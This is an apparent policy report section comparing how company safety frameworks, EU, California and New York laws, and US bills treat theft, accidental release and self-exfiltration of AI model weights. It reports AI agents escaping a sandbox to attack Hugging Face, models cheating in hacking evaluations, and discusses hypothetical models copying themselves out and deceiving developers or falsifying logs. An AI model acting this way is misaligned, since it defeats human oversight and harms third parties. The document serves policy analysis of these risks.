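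In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also objects to how much the new version leaves to Anthropic's judgement. A developer now has to make "a strong argument" that its models are safe, and Anthropic decides whether the argument for its own models is strong enough.

The case for companies acting together on security is stronger for some threats than for others. If several companies have equally dangerous models, a state can steal from whichever guards its weights worst, so one company's extra security achieves little. It achieves more when that company has the best model, because the thief has no equal substitute. The case for acting together is weaker still for self-exfiltration, because a model that copies itself out of Anthropic is just as much of a problem when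 another company has poor security.

Anthropic makes a firmer promise for one of these situations. If it has a model that crosses, or is about to cross, its automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

International agreements could also change who counts as an attacker. Anthropic recommends defending against the strongest likely thieves who are not bound by credible safety rules. It writes that parties bound by such rules need not treat one another as threats to their weights. Readers may want to check which countries a company has put in each group, since a spy agency could steal weights even if its government has signed an agreement.

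### Triggers based on misuse

Most frameworks began with the fear that people would misuse models, so they often require stronger security once a model could help make weapons. In June 2025, OpenAI added security controls as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 sets a higher security standard for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis.

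This trigger suits theft, because a model that can help make a biological weapon becomes more dangerous once someone has a copy without filters. It suits self-exfiltration less well. If Heron is weak at biology but excellent at managing servers and finding passwords, it could be the model most able to copy itself out while staying below a weapons threshold. A trigger for self-exfiltration would instead test whether Heron could reach and move its weights, and whether it showed any tendency to try.

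Anthropic has moved away from such a trigger, and OpenAI has held back from adopting one. Anthropic's first policy included a threshold for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that led to more tests but no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically, because it had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not justify ASL-3. OpenAI put autonomous replication among its research categories, for which it is still developing threat models and tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

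Most exceptions to the pattern concern hacking or AI research. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of version 2, identifies hacking as the only category in which a model's ability triggers safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. This is sensible, since hacking skills would also help a model reach its own weights. In September 2025, Google DeepMind reserved its highest security level, Level 4, for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. Meta's loss-of-control category is another exception.

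Anthropic's automated research threshold is the most important exception now, because the company has said it has met this threshold. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation plausibly causing much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, if a year of normal progress multiplies the effective scale of AI development by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by about 81, as two normal years would.

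On November 10, 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. On November 9, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's expected pace.

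The determination means that the logging, research and testing Anthropic plans for itself now apply. The industry recommendation of roughly SL4 also applies, but Anthropic has not promised to reach that level. It would therefore be misleading to report that Anthropic has "triggered its highest security requirement."

If a framework strengthens security when a model reaches a misuse threshold, it may do so too late for a model that is already good at hacking. Developers now filter dangerous biology out of some training data, and a model trained on the filtered data could become a skilled hacker long before it reached a biological threshold. This is less of a problem if a model's abilities rise together, because it would then reach a weapons threshold at about the time it became good at hacking.

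### Mistakes left to routine security

Anthropic's policy has no threshold or measure for publishing weights by accident. The word "inadvertently" appears in it twice, once about models that commit sabotage without meaning to and once about training that gives a model dangerous goals by mistake. In its Roadmap, Anthropic says its security work is meant to prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models.

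Anthropic deals with mistakes through ordinary security work. Its 2024 plans for ASL-3, which it describes as plans and not binding commitments, included standards and regular audits to catch badly configured cloud systems, and a security review of infrastructure changes. These measures should catch some of the errors that expose files. Google DeepMind (2025) writes that it also uses safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical threshold, as part of its standard development.

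A company can reasonably manage routine errors outside a document about catastrophes. But an accidental release can leave large numbers of people with a model that lacks working safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic described when it excluded some insiders. If that scenario matters most for weapons, a mistaken upload deserves at least as much attention in the framework as a secret theft.

Rules about deployment only partly cover accidental release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with High capability. Meta's framework covers its open models as well as those it keeps closed or offers through an API, and Meta says version 2 strengthens how it makes deployment decisions. But these rules apply when somebody decides to release a model. In an accidental release, nobody makes that decision, or somebody makes it without the required approval, as happened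 with WizardLM-2. To check whether a framework covers such mistakes, a reader can look for a control on the upload itself and a named person responsible for it.

### Who checks

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

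Outside reviewers have a growing role. Anthropic requires a full external review when a report on a model that crosses the automated research threshold leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic has declared the threshold met but does not think any released model has crossed it, so it could argue that this requirement does not yet apply.

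The trust can also request a review. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, but METR later reviewed parts of that report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. For the August report, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the policy's threshold of a doubling. Zinner reports that METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

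None of these reviews has to test the security of the model weights. Reviewers judge Anthropic's reasoning and evidence, and a separate review, roughly once a year, covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic could pass that separate review by publishing every report on time, even if a thief could still steal the weights.

Outsiders have a smaller formal role at the other companies. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but management decides, according to The Decoder. According to the analysis of version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, the stricter security standard is an improvement, but the new governance section is thin and the framework still relies on internal judgement.

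This makes it hard to tell which security level a company has reached. A level in a framework is usually a target the company has set. Google DeepMind calls its new standard Security Level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop much the same attackers, so a reader can't tell from the label alone how far the standard falls short of SL3.

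Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. If that were still true, they would be at least one level short of what Anthropic recommends at the threshold it has now met. But the estimate is a year and a half old, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since made large changes to their security.

### Changes after the incidents of 2026

The summer's incidents happened during testing, before the models involved had gone through the checks for a public release, so frameworks that focus on deployment were badly suited to them. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models that reach "Critical", its top level. Models rated "High" don't need them until deployment. When OpenAI published that version, it had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need.

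On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as Critical for hacking, making it the first of the company's models to reach that level in any category. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The safeguards OpenAI discusses include alignment and monitoring as well as protection against abuse by users.

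In August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared the new framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. By November it was presenting its safeguards in the order they apply to a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* starts with containing models in sandboxes during research, then covers alignment tests and monitoring for internal use, and only then public release. This order suits self-exfiltration better because a model could attempt it at any of those stages.

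Meta faced similar questions about the period before release. On August 5 it disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a hacking test and broken into a real target. Two days later, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questioning the company's sandboxing, its real-time detection and its rules on who may approve tests with reduced safeguards. Meta had already added loss of control to its framework, but this did not prevent the incident.

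Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, before Anthropic found its own incidents, and Zinner found no newer version on the company's policy page in mid-November. Later changes are in the Roadmap, which contains public goals rather than firm commitments. On October 19 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms. It also reported building a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme security, including with no outside network connection. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had not focused on the physical protection such a system would also need.

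On the same day, Anthropic retired the Roadmap's only alignment goal, which was about keeping Claude in line with its constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Anthropic had done much of the work, and one part, a routine check of training data, had found nothing that existing reviews missed. The company is considering what should replace the goal. For now, the Roadmap's security goals with deadlines deal mainly with attackers and insiders. A separate goal, due on January 1, 2027, is to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and models.

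Anthropic has also begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes requiring such evaluators by law. He had earlier described them as having access like that of employees. They could see far more than a reviewer who reads a finished report, including whether staff follow the rules for accessing the weights. How much this helps will depend on whether Anthropic lets them test those rules and publish the results.

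At the end of November Anthropic delayed its next leading model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Both Anthropic and OpenAI have now slowed down on their own, which Anthropic's policy allows but mostly does not require. The two delays don't protect weights equally well. Postponing a training run delays the creation of a more capable model that someone could steal or that could copy itself, whereas postponing a release leaves any finished weights on the developer's servers, where all three threats remain.

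## Checking which threats a law or government report covers

Laws on advanced AI usually require companies to protect model weights and to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. A law may cover a threat under one of these duties but not the other, so a reader has to check both. The European Union and California have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Three test cases

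Applying a law to specific cases reveals gaps in its definitions that are easy to miss. The cases here are new versions of Heron's three losses.

In the theft, a criminal group logs in with an engineer's stolen password and copies the weights. In the mistaken upload, an employee publishes Heron's folder on a download site, and 300 people download it overnight. In the self-copying case, Heron sends its weights to a rented server and starts a second copy there. The server's owner switches off that copy the next day. Nobody has been injured in any of the cases so far.

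The California and New York laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and impose some duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Suppose that Heron and its developer are over both thresholds, and that the developer plans to sell Heron in the EU and has signed the EU's code of practice.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

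Article 55 doesn't list the threats to the weights. Those are in the recitals, which explain a law's purpose but create no duties of their own. *Recital 115*, as the AI Act Service Desk publishes it, lists "accidental model leakage, unauthorised releases", cyberattacks and "unauthorised access or model theft" among the things providers should consider. It separates accidents from theft but doesn't mention a model that copies itself out. "Unauthorised releases" is wide enough to include that case, although the sentence is about malicious use and attacks. Recital 110 does mention models that make copies of themselves, but as a risk to society that providers should assess, not as a security problem.

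The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), requires signatories to choose which attackers they will defend against, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. It describes such a group as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which is almost exactly RAND's OC3. Whether a company must also defend against states depends on which other attackers it expects. Signing is voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

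The Code counts all three threats as "insider threats", which it defines as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, "and/or accidental model leakage". It gives model self-exfiltration as an example. A company that promises to defend against insider threats in this sense has therefore promised to do much more than vet its staff.

The measures listed for insider threats cover less than the definition does. Signatories should run background checks on staff who could reach the weights and put models in sandboxes to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, but none of the measures under that heading is aimed at accidental leakage. Elsewhere the Code calls for a register of every device that stores the weights, and for alerts when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. With an alert, Heron's developer could learn of the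 mistaken upload sooner, but the Code doesn't require a check that would block it.

Signatories don't have to apply any of this protection to a model that is less capable than an open-weight one. They must protect other models until they publish the weights or securely delete them, so a retired model in storage stays covered until an open-weight model is more capable.

### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

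Under the Code, a signatory has five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". In the glossary, "(self-)exfiltration" covers access to the weights or their transfer "from their secure storage by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". Heron's developer would therefore have to report both the theft and the self-copying within five days of learning that Heron was involved, even though nobody has been injured.

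The mistaken upload is harder to classify. The employee who moved the files had permission to handle them, so "unauthorised actor" doesn't fit well. The strangers who downloaded them had no permission, but they took them from a public site, not secure storage. The developer might still have to report the upload, because the glossary defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive list. A cautious lawyer would probably advise reporting it, but another could defend not reporting it.

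The word "serious" is also a problem, because the AI Act has its own definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49). According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide*, the incident must lead to death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights obligations, or serious damage to property or the environment. Losing control of weights is not on the list, and the Code states that the Act's definitions prevail over its own.

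Heron's developer could therefore argue that a theft with no known victims is not a serious incident. The argument is weak for a company that has signed the Code, which lists exfiltration as something to report and sets a separate deadline for it from those for deaths and damage. The argument is stronger for a company that hasn't signed and is bound only by the Act. That company might have to report the theft only if it counted as serious damage to property, which is doubtful when the thief leaves the original in place.

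*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that future incidents may fall outside the Act's reporting duty. OpenAI reported that attack but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, did not report a May incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, a public library of software. Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems incident in September. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

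OpenAI also did not report that its agents had turned a German-language website into a message board. Euractiv suggests the company may be reading the reporting duty fairly narrowly. Neither incident involved weights, but a company that reads "serious" narrowly might also not report a theft that has done no visible harm.

In October the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about that summer's break-ins. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act regulates models that companies put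 on the EU market, while most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a prototype OpenAI never planned to release. The same difficulty could arise if a thief took an unreleased model.

### California's SB 53

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

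| Event | Harm or risk required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or exfiltration | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk that comes true | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No harm, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

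Developers have to report "exfiltration of, the model weights" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Heron's developer therefore has no duty to report the theft, and the mistaken upload doesn't qualify either. Someone who stopped reading before the condition about death or injury could easily conclude that developers have to report every theft.

Whether the developer must report the self-copying case depends on how Heron got out. If Heron posed as an employee or falsified a log to hide the transfer, the developer would probably have to report it, since a copy outside the company plausibly raises the risk of a catastrophe. If Heron used a password it had come across and left an accurate record of what it did, there may be no deception and so no duty to report, even though the weights would still be on somebody else's server.

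Deception also doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack was designed to measure hacking, so the exception arguably wouldn't apply if agents deceived OpenAI during it. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule shortens the deadline but doesn't add new kinds of incident. The theft of weights that might soon help someone build a weapon is still not a critical safety incident under the first row of the table until someone is hurt.

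Without a harm requirement, a developer might have to report every employee who opened a file without permission, and serious cases could get lost among trivial ones. But the requirement works badly for theft, because the developer can't see what a thief does with the model. If criminals used Heron to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the developer might never learn that its model was involved.

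SB 53's protection rules cover more threats than its reporting rules do. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers theft by outsiders. It also covers an employee who publishes the wrong folder by mistake, because the employee is an internal party and nobody authorised the transfer. It is unclear whether a model can be a "party", but the framework must also address models that get around oversight inside the company. The law doesn't set a level of security, so each developer chooses its own measures.

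From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Even if the first summary lists no exfiltration, developers may have lost weights in ways that injured nobody. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers by the same date, so the thresholds may change.

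### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act has two versions, and much of the 2025 writing about it describes wording that no longer applies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a replacement on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, so if Heron's weights had left in early December 2026, the developer would not have had to report it in New York.

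The original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) separated the threats more clearly than any other law discussed here. Its definition of a safety incident listed "theft", "inadvertent release" and "escape" of the weights. The definition required only "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", not an injury. All three of Heron's losses would probably have met that test, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report them.

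The replacement, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), uses California's narrow list of four kinds of event, almost word for word. Developers still have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that it has happened or know enough to reasonably believe it has. This deadline is much shorter than California's. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

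The new office can write further rules and may consider asking for more reports, so part of the gap could close without a new law. Anyone using the Act in 2027 should check those rules as well as the statute.

Even summaries by people who know the Act well can mislead. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes the security duty as preventing "model theft", which is narrower than the statute's wording on unauthorised transfers. Wiley's summary says that a model evading control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it does so in a way that shows a materially increased risk, but the statute attaches that condition to deception, not evasion.

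### Which cases fall through

The table applies each set of rules to the three cases. The last row assumes that someone later dies as a result.

| Incident | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal the weights | Report to the AI Office within 5 days | No report | No report |
| An employee publishes the weights by mistake | Unclear | No report | No report |
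| The model copies itself to an outside server | Report to the AI Office within 5 days | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | Same condition, but report to the new state office within 72 hours |
| Someone dies as a result | Report within 10 days, if an earlier deadline doesn't apply | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |

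The mistaken upload is the case most likely to go unreported. Even the last row may not cover it, because the two states would have to treat downloads of files that the company itself had made public as "unauthorized access". In practice, the public would often hear about the upload anyway, since strangers can see it. The theft is the more worrying gap in the American laws, because the developer and the thieves might be the only ones who know about it.

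Other laws may still apply. For instance, EU data protection law has its own notification rules if the stolen files also contain personal data. New York's Act leaves duties under other laws in place.

### Why drafters use broad terms

Drafters probably chose words such as "exfiltration" and "unauthorised release" because narrower ones leave gaps. A law that mentioned only theft would let a company avoid reporting a self-exfiltration by arguing that nobody stole anything. Narrower terms would also cause arguments about which rule applied when a case fitted two labels, such as when criminals trick Heron into sending out its own weights.

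Broad terms also let a developer report before it knows the cause. Five days after a loss, Heron's developer may know which account the weights left through but not who was using it. Under the Code of Practice, a developer has to report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved. The first report covers what happened, to the best of the developer's knowledge, and what it has done in response. The developer can leave the root cause analysis for later reports, which are due at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The final report is due within 60 days after that.

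This is a good reason to give the threats one deadline, but it doesn't justify using one word for all of them. The original New York text named each threat and still gave them all a 72-hour deadline. A single word also makes official statistics harder to use, because a count of "exfiltrations" could include both thefts by spies and self-exfiltration by models. The Code's final reports should contain enough detail to separate them, but they go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

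### Government reports

Official reports create no legal duties, so a reader has to check how they group the threats and which actor each passage describes.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses criminals and other malicious users in one part and loss of control, which it treats as a kind of malfunction, in another. Its finding of no confirmed theft of weights is therefore evidence only about theft by people. Information about self-exfiltration is in the part on loss of control.

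The US government's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, mainly covers threats from people. Under the plan, agencies should help American developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders. The plan also encourages companies to publish open-weight models. It supports research on controlling AI systems as a scientific goal, not as part of protecting weights. Anyone citing the plan as government policy against "AI exfiltration" should make clear that this means theft.

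The UK's AI Security Institute mostly studies the models themselves. Its RepliBench tests concern a model that gets its own weights out without a thief. In July 2026 the institute reported that all five leading models it tested had tried to cheat in its hacking evaluations, at rates of 8 to 14 percent, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Attacking a system other than the intended target was among the most common methods. "Cheating", the institute's term, is accurate because no weights move. The September 2026 advisory on distillation isn't about weights either.

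### Proposals in the US Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act deals mainly with models still in their developer's possession. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, 2026, citing the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. That would help against unauthorised internal operation, and against self-exfiltration if the order came early enough. It would not affect copies that a thief or downloader already holds.

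The bill's reporting duty also has gaps. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* lists the events that would trigger it: ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, a model that sabotages an instruction to shut down, a model that hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, and a loss-of-control scenario. Heron's self-copying could well count as loss of control. The theft and the mistaken upload would probably not qualify until they caused deaths or damage on that scale.

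The duty also applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so on its face the bill would not have required a report of the incident its sponsors cited. The draft is dated July 13, before anyone outside the two companies knew about the attack, which may explain the mismatch. California's exception is narrower because it covers only tests designed to elicit the deception in question.

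Three broader proposals were pending in Congress in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) says all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This rule covers deliberate releases, so it would not address any of Heron's three types of loss unless the regulator made good security a condition of approval. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would not by itself require a particular level of weight security.

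The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the most relevant to self-exfiltration. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This covers the Hugging Face attack and could also cover what a self-exfiltrated copy does after it leaves. The Act fits theft poorly, because a thief who uses a stolen model to attack a hospital intends the attack.

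## Setting policy priorities with the threats kept apart

Campaigners for new AI policy often treat one threat as the whole problem. Those who focus mainly on theft tend to want secrecy and government protection. Those who focus mainly on models escaping on their own want containment, alignment research and slower development. Mistaken uploads call for release checks and liability rules, but most public debate about releases concerns weights that developers publish on purpose.

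### Secrecy and the race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known argument based on the threat of theft in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, to decide military competition between states. AI companies would therefore have to withstand "the full force of foreign espionage", when at the time they could barely stop amateur hackers. He conceded that stealing GPT-4's weights would matter little, but he thought the companies could not wait to improve their security because they were already developing the research secrets behind later models.

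If the main danger is a rival state, putting the government in charge of AI development can seem a natural next step. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the programme that built the first atomic bombs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports on a year-long study of how the US could secure such a project and how it could fail. Based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former state hackers, it concludes that securing the project would not be easy.

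*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes what might follow a theft. After Chinese spies steal a model called Agent-2, the US government adds military and intelligence staff to the developer's security team, and the president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese rival. Everyone who works on the models needs a security clearance within two months. Some foreign employees lose their jobs or their access, as do people who sympathise with AI safety, who might become whistleblowers, but one spy remains in place.

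Months later, the developer's safety team finds signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The team wants to stop using it, but others reply that China is only two months behind. By then Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity, partly because of the risk of Chinese infiltration. The response to theft has removed some of the people most likely to raise the alarm and helped put an untrustworthy model in charge of the defences. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer this as a forecast, not a recommendation. It is not evidence that events will go this way, but a frightened government might make each of these decisions.

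In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a national AI project because they expect China to attack the site, which satellites could easily spot, rather than accept American dominance. They also consider security that would keep out a superpower "implausible". Such security could take years to build, and it would drive abroad the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. The three authors would instead protect weights against well-resourced terrorists and against insiders who want to release a model on principle.

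Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between superpowers. A state racing for dominance would have to expect rivals to sabotage its project, first by secretly spoiling training runs and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their escalation ladder lists the theft of weights as a form of covert sabotage, but theft fits poorly there because the victim keeps its model and the thief's own research speeds up. In *AI 2027*, stealing an earlier model would have sped up Chinese AI research by nearly 50 percent.

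### Containment and slower development

For a model that might exfiltrate itself, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend limiting its hacking skills, cutting its connections to outside networks and monitoring it closely. They acknowledge that these measures have drawbacks. Containment tests use computing power that could have gone into building better models, and thorough human review limits machines to human speed. Developers under competitive pressure will be tempted to skimp on these measures, which is why many people who first focus on containment end up arguing for slower development.

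After the July attack on Hugging Face, the Center for AI Safety argued that computer security would take years to become good enough for robust containment, while AI capabilities would improve much faster. It therefore expects many more breakouts "unless AI development is deliberately slowed down".

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later. The signatories warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI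 development".

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count from the day of publication, in which the signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories wanted government help because no company can realistically slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same difficulty.

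The group behind *AI 2027* had gone further earlier that month. It proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as an arms control deal, under which the US and China would jointly regulate the most advanced AI development so that neither had to worry that the other was cutting corners. Such a deal is hard to combine with the secrecy Aschenbrenner wants, because each country would have to let the other see much of its research.

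Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would work, because armed forces want some of the capabilities that would trigger it and no country can yet verify that another has stopped. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" accept that the verification tools are missing and want governments to help build them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether verification is achievable. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest one possible method, in which an AI inspector would examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project complied, without giving away its secrets.

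### Mistakes, liability and open weights

Hardly anyone has built an AI policy around accidental release. The closest debate is about deliberate publication, which has similar consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing those weights to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use biological weapons. They propose an international ban on publishing models that match expert virologists.

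They also want the law to presume that developers are partly responsible when someone uses their AI to cause serious harm. This presumption suits accidental release well, since the developer controls the upload and can easily check it. It is harder to justify after a theft by a leading spy agency, which might have succeeded against even a careful developer. A ban on publication would need release gates to catch mistaken uploads.

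Technology companies defended open weights in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24, after reports that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The letter's first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, and Microsoft later reported more than 270. The signatories argue that open models lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release, but say that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

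Dario Amodei replied on July 27 in a statement on Anthropic's website. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and distinguished two dangers. The first is that an authoritarian government builds stronger AI than the US has, and he recommended controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation to address it. The second is that people misuse powerful models or the models are misaligned. For this he recommended mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

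Because he keeps the dangers apart, he can explain why stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would address neither. The ban wouldn't prevent a model from being trained in secret for the Chinese army, and such a model might be the most dangerous of all. It would also be unlikely to affect terrorists, since it would apply to legitimate businesses. He also disputes that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing a defence could take years.

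Amodei's measures would do little about mistakes like Microsoft's with WizardLM-2, because a testing rule doesn't by itself block an upload.

OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" and was a later signatory of the letter on open weights. The two positions are compatible, because a company can publish models that add little danger and still want a way to slow automated research on much stronger ones.

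### Evidence that belongs to another threat

An argument can go wrong when it uses evidence about one threat to support a remedy for another. The companies defending open weights write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Hidden failures are a fair reason to let more people examine a model. But the risk of a breach is not a good reason to publish it, because theft gives the weights to one group, at least at first, while publication gives them to everyone. If a model is dangerous in the wrong hands, the chance of theft is a reason to guard it better.

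Platformer wrote that a model able to escape its sandbox "could eventually exfiltrate its weights". That is possible, and the July agents showed hacking skill and a willingness to exceed instructions, both of which such a model would need. But nobody has reported that the agents tried to copy their weights. The incident is strong evidence that better sandboxes and faster responses to alerts are needed, but weaker evidence for any particular estimate of the risk of self-exfiltration.

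The Center for AI Safety's case for slowing down relies on the same incident. Some of the causes were specific and fixable, including a badly isolated package server and an alert that staff dismissed. The incident supports a general slowdown only if developers will keep making such mistakes faster than they can fix them. Anthropic's separate incidents give that claim some support. "Pacing the Frontier" does not mention breakouts. It argues from the speed of automated research, so fixing every sandbox would not weaken its argument.

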